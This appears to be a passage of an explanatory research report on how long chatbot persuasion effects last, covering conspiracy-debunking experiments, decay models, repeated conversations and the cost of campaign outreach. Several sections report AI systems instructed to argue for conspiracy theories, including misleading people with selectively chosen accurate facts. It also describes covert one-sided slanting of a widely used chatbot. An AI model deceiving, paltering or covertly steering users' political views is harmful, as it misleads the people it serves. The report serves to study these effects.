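How much of these effects would be left after a year? The simplest assumption is constant proportional decay, in which the effect loses the same share of whatever remains every day. Its half-life is the time it takes to halve, and a single retention figure is enough to calculate it:

**half-life = days until follow-up × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ retention)**

This arithmetic gives a half-life of about 24 days when 42% of the effect remains after 30 days, 20 days when 36% remains after 30 days, and 43 days when 57% remains after 35 days. These half-lives are not the researchers' own estimates, and they are imprecise. For example, the rough interval around Chen and colleagues' 57% corresponds to half-lives from 25 to 88 days.

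If the effect of one conversation has a half-life of 24 days, it halves about 15 times in a year, so a 10-point effect would shrink to less than a thousandth of a point. With a half-life of 43 days, it would shrink to about 0.03 points over the same period.

But the retention figures don't show that the effect shrinks by the same proportion each week. A person might forget most of an AI's statistics within days but keep the conclusion for years. The average effect would then drop quickly and level off. Some people could also lose the new opinion within a week or two while others keep it for months. Decay would then slow over time, because more and more of the remaining effect would be in people who lose it slowly.

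The table shows how a hypothetical 10-point effect would fade under each assumption. In the mixed case, the effect has a half-life of 7 days for half of the people and 90 days for the other half. In the plateau case, only part of the effect fades, with a half-life of 3 days.

| Days after the chat | Constant half-life of 24 days | Mix of fast and slow | Quick fall to a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
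| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 365 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

All three curves fit equally well when the immediate effect is 10 points and 42% of it remains after a month. Depending on the curve, the effect after a year is either gone or still above 4 points.

Older experiments without AI found both short-lived and long-lasting effects. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where television adverts for the incumbent ran. The adverts strongly affected voting preferences, but only briefly. In an experiment published in 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to Miami voters' doorsteps for conversations of about ten minutes on prejudice against transgender people. The reduction in prejudice was still there three months later. An effect with a half-life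 of 24 days would have shrunk to about 7% of its original size by then.

Chen and colleagues drew on training materials from doorstep canvassing when they wrote their chatbot's instructions, so a chatbot's effect might level off after the first few weeks, as canvassing's does. Their last survey, at five weeks, was too early to tell. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs have followed participants for two months.

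### What more follow-up dates would settle

Another survey at one month would do little to distinguish the three curves, because they all pass through the same point then. A survey after a week would help, and one after three months would help more. Researchers need at least two follow-ups to estimate both how fast the effect declines and the level at which it settles, if it does, and a third to check whether the curve has the right shape. Sehgal and colleagues had two, but with about 325 parents per group, the remaining effects were too small to trace a curve.

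Distinguishing a plateau of 4.2 points from a remaining effect of 0.7 points after 90 days would require about 800 returning participants in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Distinguishing the mixed case from constant decay would require about 3,000. Adjusting for participants' first answers would reduce these numbers, but researchers would need to recruit more people to allow for dropout.

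Surveying the same people repeatedly could also change the result, since each survey may remind them of the conversation or of their last answer. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning each participant to a single follow-up date, but they would need a larger sample.

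## The conspiracy-belief studies and their two-month results

The best-known evidence that one AI conversation can change minds for months concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue with believers for about eight minutes on average. Belief in the theory they discussed fell by around 20%, and two months later it was still about as low. *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it in June 2026, and the researchers released corrected data that September. Their corrected summary makes the same main claims, but the detailed estimates from 2024 predate the correction and may be slightly off.

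### Inside the study

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence. The participant then rated their confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), and the researchers excluded anyone who gave it less than 50.

A computer then assigned 60% of the participants to a chat in which the AI argued against their theory. The AI had their description, evidence and rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The chat lasted three rounds, and the AI's replies often ran to hundreds of words. The other 40% chatted with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, both groups rated the same sentence again.

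Believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence. Two people may both think the US government staged the 9/11 attacks, one because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel, the other because of how a neighbouring building collapsed. A standard rebuttal might address neither point. GPT-4 Turbo could tell the first person that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, and leave out arguments that don't address that person's evidence.

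| Sample | Treatment effect in points (95% interval) | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 1.15 |
| Study 2 | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) | 0.79 |
| Supplementary study, less attentive respondents | 11.0 (5.9 to 16.1) | 0.53 |

In Study 1, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before describing one they believed, which may have suggested answers to them. Study 2 dropped that questionnaire and disabled copying and pasting, so participants couldn't easily have a chatbot write their answers.

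The effects look especially large in standard deviations (SDs) because the researchers kept only believers, those who scored 50 or above, which narrowed the spread of answers. The figures for Study 1 imply an SD of only about 15 points. With an SD of 25, the same 16.8-point effect would be 0.67 SD.

The 20% is a reduction in the average rating, not the share of people who stopped believing. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that published an interview with Rand, claims that most participants changed their mind, but in Study 1, 27.4% of the treatment group ended with a rating below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

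Belief also fell among people who seemed hard to persuade. The effect was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 for theories about COVID-19. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, it was 5.8 points, though the interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4. Belief tended to fall more among people who had more trust in AI and public institutions.

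### After ten days and two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand surveyed the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months. Since the end of the chat, average belief had moved by about 0.6 points at 10 days and 0.03 points at two months (95% interval for the two-month change: −2.2 to 2.3). If that interval also applies to the change in the treatment effect, between 86% and 114% of the effect remained after two months. Had the effect decayed with the half-lives of 20 to 43 days that fit the political follow-ups, only about 2 to 6 of the 16.8 points would have remained.

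The ten-day survey showed no quick drop followed by a plateau, so the effect seems to have stayed roughly flat from the first day.

Dropout doesn't explain this result. About 14% of participants did not return, and when the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), or 76% of the immediate effect. The same assumption lowered the share retained in the US election experiment to 25%. Losing the whole effect in 14% of participants would alone reduce the immediate effect from 16.8 points to 14.4. The effect may also have faded slightly among those who returned, since 12.7 is lower than 14.4, but that difference is well within what chance could produce.

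The conversation also affected theories that the AI had not discussed. Average belief in the 15 well-known theories fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 in the control group. After two months, the treatment group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level. Costello and colleagues call this spillover. It occurred between beliefs held by the same person, so it doesn't show that participants influenced their friends.

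The change was larger for theories that participants had believed at the start. Belief in these fell by 9.39 points in the treatment group and 3.32 in the control group, a difference of about 6.1 points. Two months later the difference was 5.3 points, or 88% of the initial difference. The drop in the control group is probably regression to the mean. The theories that a participant rated above 50 include some that the person rated too high by accident, and those ratings tend to be lower the next time.

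In Study 2, the researchers asked what participants would do about other believers. The treatment group was more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory (by about 0.39 SD) and to ignore believers or argue against them (by about 0.42 SD). Their interest in joining protests supporting the theory did not fall detectably, perhaps because few people wanted to join one in the first place. Participants gave these answers right after the chat, and the researchers did not check whether anyone unfollowed an account.

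### The expression of concern and the correction

A journal issues an expression of concern to warn readers about a possible problem while it is still investigating. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (2026) reports that the paper and its published analysis code applied different screening criteria, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers had reported both problems to *Science* themselves. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

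Some of the inconsistencies appear in the 2024 manuscript. In its results section, 72.2% of the 1,055 people in Study 1 were believers, which would be about 762. The figure in its methods section is 774, but subtracting the exclusions listed there leaves 753. The manuscript also lists the ten-day change as 0.63, with an interval centred on −0.63.

The corrected files are in the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). After screening, 748 participants remain in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the chat and entered the main analyses. The original summary counted 2,190 believers.

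A change of this size could hardly have created the immediate effect. If the correction had only removed 26 people from Study 1, all of them in the treatment group, and each had dropped 50 points more than everyone else, the average effect would have fallen by about 3 points. This is a rough check, because the real correction may have swapped some participants for others.

The correction does less to support the two-month result. Only Study 1 had follow-up surveys, so the result depends on at most 748 people, minus those who dropped out. The correction also keeps the original rules about whose answers count in the follow-up analysis, so it repairs the data but doesn't test whether the effect would last as well under different rules. If the original rules happened to exclude people who had gone back to their old belief, measured retention would be too high in both the original and corrected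 analyses. The researchers have released the code and data needed to rebuild the analysis, so others can try different rules.

The intervals also need some caution because the corrected calculations use standard errors that assume answers vary equally in both groups. The 2024 paper described robust standard errors, which allow the variation to differ. Equal variation is doubtful here, because some people in the treatment group gave up their theory while others barely changed their minds.

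### Replications and variants

The strongest support for the immediate effect comes from independent replication. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the paper's results in two experiments.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin and colleagues (2025), tested whether chatbots persuade people because people see machines as neutral or very knowledgeable. According to Rand's slides about the project, the researchers randomly introduced the chatbot to the 955 participants as an AI or as "an expert" and varied whether it wrote in a more human way. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the change in belief did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

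*Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 participants, compared eight versions of a debunking chat with GPT-4, and belief fell in most of them. According to To Vima, the findings suggest that the chatbot works by explaining relevant facts clearly. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly cited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. But people don't always know what changed their mind, so the random variation between conversations is better evidence than their explanations.

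The effect extends to conspiracy theories that involve prejudice. In an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a debunking chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced that belief. Participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably.

Theories about recent events are a different test because the AI has few established facts to use. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. The researchers later added an experiment on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, which brought the total to 1,514 believers, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. Some participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini for about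 seven minutes. Others received a fact sheet with 15 items, and the control group discussed cats and dogs.

The chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points compared with the control group, and was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. When little evidence was available, it warned people against jumping to conclusions and asked them to question their own evidence. This was a smaller reduction than in the 2024 study, possibly because the AI had fewer facts, but the experiments also used different models and theories. In the HPV trial, by contrast, a leaflet did at least as well as a chatbot. A general text may be enough for parents with common worries about a vaccine, but not for people who each have their own theory.

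Two months after the first shooting, someone tried to kill Trump again, and the researchers surveyed participants from their first experiment. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of the other participants of believing that the truth about the new attempt would be hidden from the public. If 40% of the others believed this, for instance, half the odds would correspond to 25%. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive. Both follow-ups suggest that some of the effect can sometimes carry over to a new event, but they don't show how much of the change in the original belief lasted.

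### When the chatbot argues for the conspiracy

Debunking could last because the AI is usually right. To test this, researchers would need to measure how long people keep a conspiracy belief that an AI has talked them into. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, measured the immediate effect. Their 2,724 American participants each named a theory they were unsure about, with a starting rating between 25 and 75. Each participant then talked with a GPT-4o chatbot assigned to argue for or against the theory.

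| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 points | 11.2 points |

These figures are changes in answers from before the chat to after it, not treatment effects, because no participants had a neutral conversation for comparison. But participants were randomly assigned to opposite arguments and their answers moved in opposite directions, so a general drift in answers can't explain both changes.

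OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to be accurate made a large one. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the chatbot with this instruction didn't do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting facts. When it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, though, promoting a theory raised belief by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. The chatbot could mislead people with accurate claims by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which researchers call paltering.

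As soon as participants who had heard arguments for a theory gave their final answers, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them, and a second chat corrected the false claims. After this correction, belief in the experiment without safeguards fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. Correcting these participants was responsible, but it left no uncorrected group to survey two months later, so the experiments can't show whether a false belief lasts as long as a correction.

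Very large changes, however, were more common among participants whose chatbot argued against a theory. In the same experiment, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments in favour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting changes of belief, but say this needs more research.

### Why the effect may have lasted

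None of these experiments compared how quickly conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions return to their earlier levels under the same conditions. Nearly all of the change in conspiracy beliefs remained after two months, while roughly half or less of the change in policy opinions remained after one. That difference could come from the topic, the participants, what they heard afterwards, or how researchers measured the effects.

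Costello and colleagues think the effect probably lasted because of the topic and the arguments. They think participants seriously considered the AI's evidence. Psychologists call this the central route to persuasion and associate it with lasting change. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. When participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, the AI did not reduce belief, although there were too few of these participants to say much. *Just the facts* and the experiment with the accurate chatbot also suggest that evidence matters for the immediate effect.

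The evidence that specific facts make the effect last is weaker. To test this, researchers would have to randomly vary whether the AI uses specific facts and then follow up both groups, and none of the published results described here include such a test. Facts also can't be sufficient on their own. The chatbots in the British policy experiments made many factual claims too, and more than half of their effect was gone within a month. In the HPV trial, the chatbots even had access to each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and the researchers detected no effect after 45 days.

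A narrower version of the explanation is more plausible. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and a believer may hold it because of two or three pieces of evidence. Once that evidence is refuted, the person may have little reason to return to the belief. An opinion on taxes or immigration also depends on values, interests and party loyalty, which are still there a month after the chat.

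The participants' high starting scores are a less convincing explanation. They make regression to the mean likely, but it also affects the control group, so comparing the two groups removes it. In Study 1, the control group's belief in the discussed theory fell by only about 1% during the chat. A large immediate effect also doesn't require high starting scores, since people who were unsure moved by about 12 points when GPT-4o argued against their theory. No one has tested whether unsure people keep the change for two months.

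People may also have heard few arguments for their old theory after the chat. During an election, voters keep seeing adverts and news about the candidates, while someone who has stopped believing that the moon landing was fake may go months without discussing it. Some believers, though, have friends or favourite websites that repeat the theory every week, and the second chat in the 2026 experiments shows how quickly a new belief can reverse when someone argues against it. Study 2 participants said they would avoid accounts that promoted their theory, which would protect the change if they followed through. But the researchers measured those intentions in Study 2 and durability in Study 1, so we can't tell whether the two are connected.

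Comparing theories that are in the news with theories that are mostly forgotten could test whether counter-argument causes the effect to fade. If it does, belief in election fraud should return faster than belief in a faked moon landing. Study 1 is too small to settle this, because 748 participants spread over a dozen topics leave about 60 per topic, divided between treatment and control.

The two-month survey could have overstated how much of the effect lasted, because it had no disguise comparable to Walter's and some participants may have repeated the rating they remembered. Most of the political follow-ups had the same weakness but still found substantial fading. Memory could explain the difference only if people better remember their rating of a theory they described than their rating of a policy a computer chose for them.

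The researchers tested only one of these explanations, dropout, directly on the two-month effect, and it accounts for little of it. The change seems most likely to have lasted because the rebuttals were specific and participants met little opposition afterward. If it lasted mainly because nobody argued back, a chatbot campaigning for a candidate is unlikely to have such a lasting effect, because the other side will keep campaigning.

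## What repeated conversations add

Someone who talks to a persuasive chatbot may talk to it again before the effect of the first conversation has completely faded. How far a series of conversations could move a person depends mostly on how quickly each effect fades and whether later conversations work as well as the first. Few experiments have measured these two things, and most of those have serious gaps.

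### How the total could build up

Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month about the same policy. Each conversation adds e points to their agreement, and a share r of the total survives until the next one:

**total after this conversation = e + r × total after the last one**

With e = 10 and r = 0.4, the totals are 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2, and they level off near 16.7. At that level, the person loses 10 points over the month and regains them in the next conversation. In general, the totals level off at e ÷ (1 − r). These values are illustrative, although r = 0.4 is within the range measured in the political follow-ups after about a month.

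The person peaks at 16.7 points right after each conversation, falls to 6.7 points just before the next one, and averages about 11 points over the month.

If nothing faded (r = 1), the total would rise by 10 points every month and reach 120 after a year, which is impossible on a 0–100 scale. A second model avoids this by having each conversation add less as the person nears a limit. Suppose the limit is 50 points of movement (G), and each conversation closes a fifth (c = 0.2) of the remaining gap. The first conversation still adds 10 points, but someone who has already moved 30 gains only 4. The total levels off at cG ÷ (1 − r(1 − c)), which is about 14.7 points when r = 0.4 and 50 when nothing fades.

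The table gives the total in points right after the last conversation of a year.

| Hypothetical pattern | Every conversation adds 10 points | Every conversation closes a fifth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly conversations, 40% of the total survives each month | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| Weekly conversations, same rate of fading | 52 | 28 |
| Monthly conversations, 40% of each effect is permanent and the rest fades within the month | 54 | 34 |
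| Monthly conversations, nothing fades | 120 (impossible) | 47 |

When effects fade quickly, saturation hardly matters because people never get close to the limit. Persistence matters much more. In both the first and third rows, the effect of a conversation falls to 40% of its initial size after a month, but after a year of monthly conversations, the total in the third row is two to three times the total in the first. Whether effects eventually stop fading makes little difference to the immediate effect of one conversation, but it is therefore the main source of uncertainty in any forecast about repeated ones.

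Frequency matters about as much, but the weekly row is based on the doubtful assumption that each of four conversations in a month is as effective as a single conversation would be on its own.

Constant fading also makes the total in the first row depend almost entirely on how effective recent conversations were. If later conversations add only 5 points each, the total settles at 8.3, and if they add 15, it settles at 25. Single-conversation experiments measure the effect of the first conversation, which in this model contributes least to the long-run total.

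### Familiar claims and trusted advisers

Repetition can make a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They think people find a familiar statement easier to understand and mistake that ease for accuracy. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which even people who knew a subject well were vulnerable to repeated falsehoods about it. A chatbot that makes the same claim every month might therefore become more persuasive. But if AI persuades mainly by supplying new information, as the British policy experiments suggest, a chatbot that repeats itself could become less persuasive.

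Users might also trust a chatbot more as they gain experience with it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that have a correct answer, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an AI, for up to five minutes each. Depending on the condition, the AI argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation showed how much participants relied on it by then.

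When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two AIs were equally persuasive. Participants tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start rather than gradually coming to trust it, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

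Voters rarely get this kind of feedback. Nobody reveals the correct answer after a conversation about immigration, so people may not notice that a chatbot has been misleading them for months. They do get feedback when they ask for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, and a good record there might make them trust the same chatbot on politics. In one of the experiments, a record of being right increased reliance on the AI more than it increased reliance on human advisers. But all the questions were similar, so the experiments can't show whether trust carries over from recipes to politics. Participants also had all five conversations in one sitting, so the results are weak evidence about how trust develops over a year.

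### A month of daily conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that measured attachment. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warmest joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experience. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version and a topic, either personal matters or British policy.

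People enjoyed the warm versions less as the weeks went on but became more attached to them. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their sadness when a conversation ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the study. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they consider an early sign of dependence.

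Participants who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance with questions such as whether participants had acted on the AI's advice. The gap was 7.2 points in the first week and grew to 10.1 points by the fourth.

Some participants used a version of the AI that could draw on their earlier chats. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version that could not. But memory made little difference to most outcomes, including how engaging people found the AI. This is some evidence against the idea that a chatbot's influence grows mainly because it remembers its users, although a month is a short time and these outcomes were not political opinions.

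The trial comes closest to measuring cumulative persuasion in its results on AI consciousness. After four weeks, participants who had talked to a warm version scored 4.9 points higher on the belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings than those who had talked to a cold one. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The difference between the warm and cold groups in that study was 0.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

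Kirk and colleagues conclude that this change in belief requires repeated interaction. That's plausible, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Also, the people who had one conversation had a month to forget it, while the others had been talking to the AI until the end. A large immediate effect that faded would therefore look the same as no effect.

The short study would probably also have missed an effect that builds up without fading, since 4.9 points split equally across twenty doses is only about a quarter of a point per dose. The result does show that a month of exposure can measurably change a belief when the groups differ in the AI's manner rather than in an open argument.

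### Do people get tired of being persuaded?

Only some versions of the AI bored people during the month-long trial. Engagement fell by 0.17 points per session with the warm versions but rose by 0.19 points with the cold ones, while ratings of helpfulness stayed about the same. An AI that people use for practical tasks may therefore retain users better than one that entertains them. Boredom could also affect how much people use an AI more than it affects how much each conversation influences them. The researchers paid their participants, and 89% finished the study, but bored users outside a study can close the app.

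Rani and colleagues test more directly whether persuasion weakens over repeated conversations. Their participants judged whether news items were real or fake at weeks 0, 2 and 4. At each session, a GPT-4o chatbot discussed four items with them and tried to persuade them of the right answer when they were wrong. The conversations raised their accuracy by 22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 percentage points in the three sessions, respectively.

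The last gain began from a lower starting point, so it may not reflect growing influence, although Rani and colleagues suggest it could. Before the chats, participants were 3.4 percentage points more accurate in week 2 than in week 0, and 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, although neither difference was statistically significant. Adding the gains to these starting points puts accuracy with the AI in weeks 0, 2 and 4 at about 22, 19 and 19 points above the week 0 starting point. Participants reached nearly the same accuracy with the chatbot each time, which is evidence against both growing trust and growing resistance.

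This analysis includes only 67 of the 105 people recruited. Each session used new items, so the analysis shows whether people keep following an AI's advice, not whether repeated arguments about one belief have a cumulative effect. The AI was also usually right. People might have learned to resist an AI that misled them, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that they would need to find out they had been misled.

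Four weeks of good advice from the AI didn't make participants better at spotting fake news on their own. Right after using the AI, they judged new items without help, and they were 15.3 percentage points less accurate on these in week 4 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign of dependence on the AI. But the study had no comparison group that did the same tasks without ever using the AI, so the decline could also come from fatigue or loss of interest.

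### Warnings

People may resist persuasion more when they see it coming, which psychologists call forewarning. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short text just before an AI tried to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The text explained that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

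The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which position the AI would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Participants' trust in AI in general did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them more careful in that conversation without putting them off chatbots altogether. The paper, from September 2026, has not been peer reviewed.

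The reduction looks smaller in points. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points, so a 48% reduction would be about 4 points, but the pooled reduction was only 2.1. This is probably because the two averages weight the two experiments differently. The 8.4 points are a before-and-after change, and the AI usually argued against the participant's starting position, so some of the change may be regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. If so, the warning removed more than 48% of the real persuasion. On the other hand, some warned participants may have reported less change because they thought the researchers wanted them to resist.

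How much a warning reduces persuasion over repeated conversations depends on whether it keeps working. If it halved the effect of every monthly conversation, the ceiling in the first model would fall from 16.7 points to 8.3. If people forgot it after the first conversation, the total would be back near 16.7 within a few months. Orchinik and Rand tested only single conversations that began right after the warning. People might also stop reading a label they see every day.

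Knowing about an AI's purpose doesn't make people immune, however, as the election experiments show.

### Four weeks of Talk2AI

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the study that best resembles repeated persuasion on one topic, apart from an eight-week field experiment on stealth persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. Its data come from Italian adults who talked to an AI once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each participant kept the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) and the same model (from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral) throughout. Each session began with a message of at least 50 words from the participant and lasted ten turns.

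In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed two ratings that participants gave after each session: how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Participants' ratings of how convinced they were mostly stayed near the first one, typically rising or falling by about 10 points from one week to the next. Those who began very convinced rarely became much less so. Participants who trusted AI more reported that the conversations had changed their opinion more.

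It would be easy to conclude that repeated conversations add little, but the design doesn't support that, for several reasons:

- Everyone talked to an AI, so there is no control group to show how conviction would have changed without the conversations.
- The researchers did not ask about conviction before the first conversation. Suppose that conversation had moved everyone by 10 points and the next three had kept them there. The four ratings would look just as stable as if the AI had never moved anyone.
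- The AI had no position to argue for. Its instructions were to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep its replies short and stay on the topic. Someone worried about climate change may have ended up with better arguments for the same view.
- Participants judged their own change of opinion, and the question did not ask about its direction. A rating of 50 could come from a person who had become more worried about the climate or less.

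Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge the problem of self-reports and treat participants' ratings of opinion change as a sense of having been influenced rather than a measure of lasting change, but their title makes a stronger claim. Participants also rated their own trust in AI, so people who tend to choose high numbers would score high on both trust and opinion change even if trust had no effect on persuasion.

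Dropout was also severe. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions and 770 (29% of registrants) passed the quality checks. People who found the AI irritating or unconvincing could leave at any point during the three weeks, so the final sample may underrepresent them.

Measured traits and features of the conversations explained about 17% of the variation in self-reported change, but allowing for stable differences between individuals raised this to 55%. Some people seem to report being influenced repeatedly, while others hardly ever do. If these reports reflect real persuasion, averages could hide large differences in how influence accumulates. Suppose half the population gains 20 points from each monthly conversation and the other half gains nothing. The average effect of one conversation is still 10 points, but in the first model the total would level off at 33 points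 for one half and zero for the other.

### Separating the first session from the second

A better design measures opinions before and after every session. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 527 Americans over two sessions 14 days apart. In each session, most participants argued with an AI about a political issue, either for their own view or against it. The four measurements let the researchers separate changes during each session from changes between the two.

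Among participants who defended their own view while the AI presented the other side, the general tendency to consider other people's perspectives rose slightly in the first session. The second session produced no detectable further increase, and the change over the whole study was not significant. Participants who had to argue against their own view showed no significant change in either session, but their scores rose during the two weeks between sessions.

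Each session covered a different issue, so the experiment can't show whether repeated arguments about the same policy have a cumulative effect. The analysis of changes over time was also exploratory, and its comparison group without AI had only ten people. But the results show why researchers need measurements before and after each session. A study that surveyed these participants only at the start and end of the experiment would have found no significant change in either group and missed the changes in between.

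### When Fox News viewers watched CNN

Experiments with other media have tested much longer exposure. In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla, who also ran the Miami canvassing experiment, paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month. The maximum of 28 hours equals almost 190 nine-minute chats. Soon afterward, these viewers differed from the control group in some of their factual beliefs and opinions, including on the pandemic and voting by mail. Most were committed partisans, and the experiment took place during a presidential campaign, so sustained exposure can influence even people with firm views.

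When the researchers surveyed the viewers again about two months later, most of the differences had disappeared. The first model shows a similar pattern. If the monthly conversations stop, the total falls from 16.7 points to 6.7 after one month and 2.7 after two, because a total built over a year fades at the same rate as the effect of a single conversation. If 40% of each effect were permanent, most of the total would remain.

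But most of the viewers had also gone back to watching Fox, and what they heard there may have changed their minds back. In that case, the experiment is better evidence that a steady source keeps opinions in place than that people forget what persuaded them. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might never go two months without it, so its influence might not get the chance to fade.

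## Exposure to AI persuasion in ordinary use

In Zaller's two-step model, people have to receive a persuasive message before they can accept or reject it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure, which guarantees the first step.

Outside experiments, AI persuasion can reach people in two main ways. A campaign can invite strangers to talk to its chatbot, but inviting them costs money and usually fails. Alternatively, whoever controls a chatbot that people already use can make it favour one side of an issue. That chatbot already has its users' attention, but it can favour a side only when they raise the issue.

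### What it costs to start a conversation

In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of the first route. In their first experiment, a video and a chatbot each raised support for a college tuition policy by about 5 percentage points at the five-week follow-up. They counted each extra supporter as a persuaded voter, although agreeing with a policy doesn't always change someone's vote.

Chen and colleagues then adjusted the video's effect for real life. Participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, whereas people can ignore a YouTube advert even if they can't skip it. The team asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would carry over to such adverts, and 12 answered. Their median estimate was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The team used the lowest estimate, which implies one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. Practitioners put the price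 of 1,000 views at $50 in the 2024 election, so each persuaded voter would cost $100.

For the chatbot, they measured the cost of recruitment by advertising on Meta's platforms and also worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific.

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advert | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
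| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

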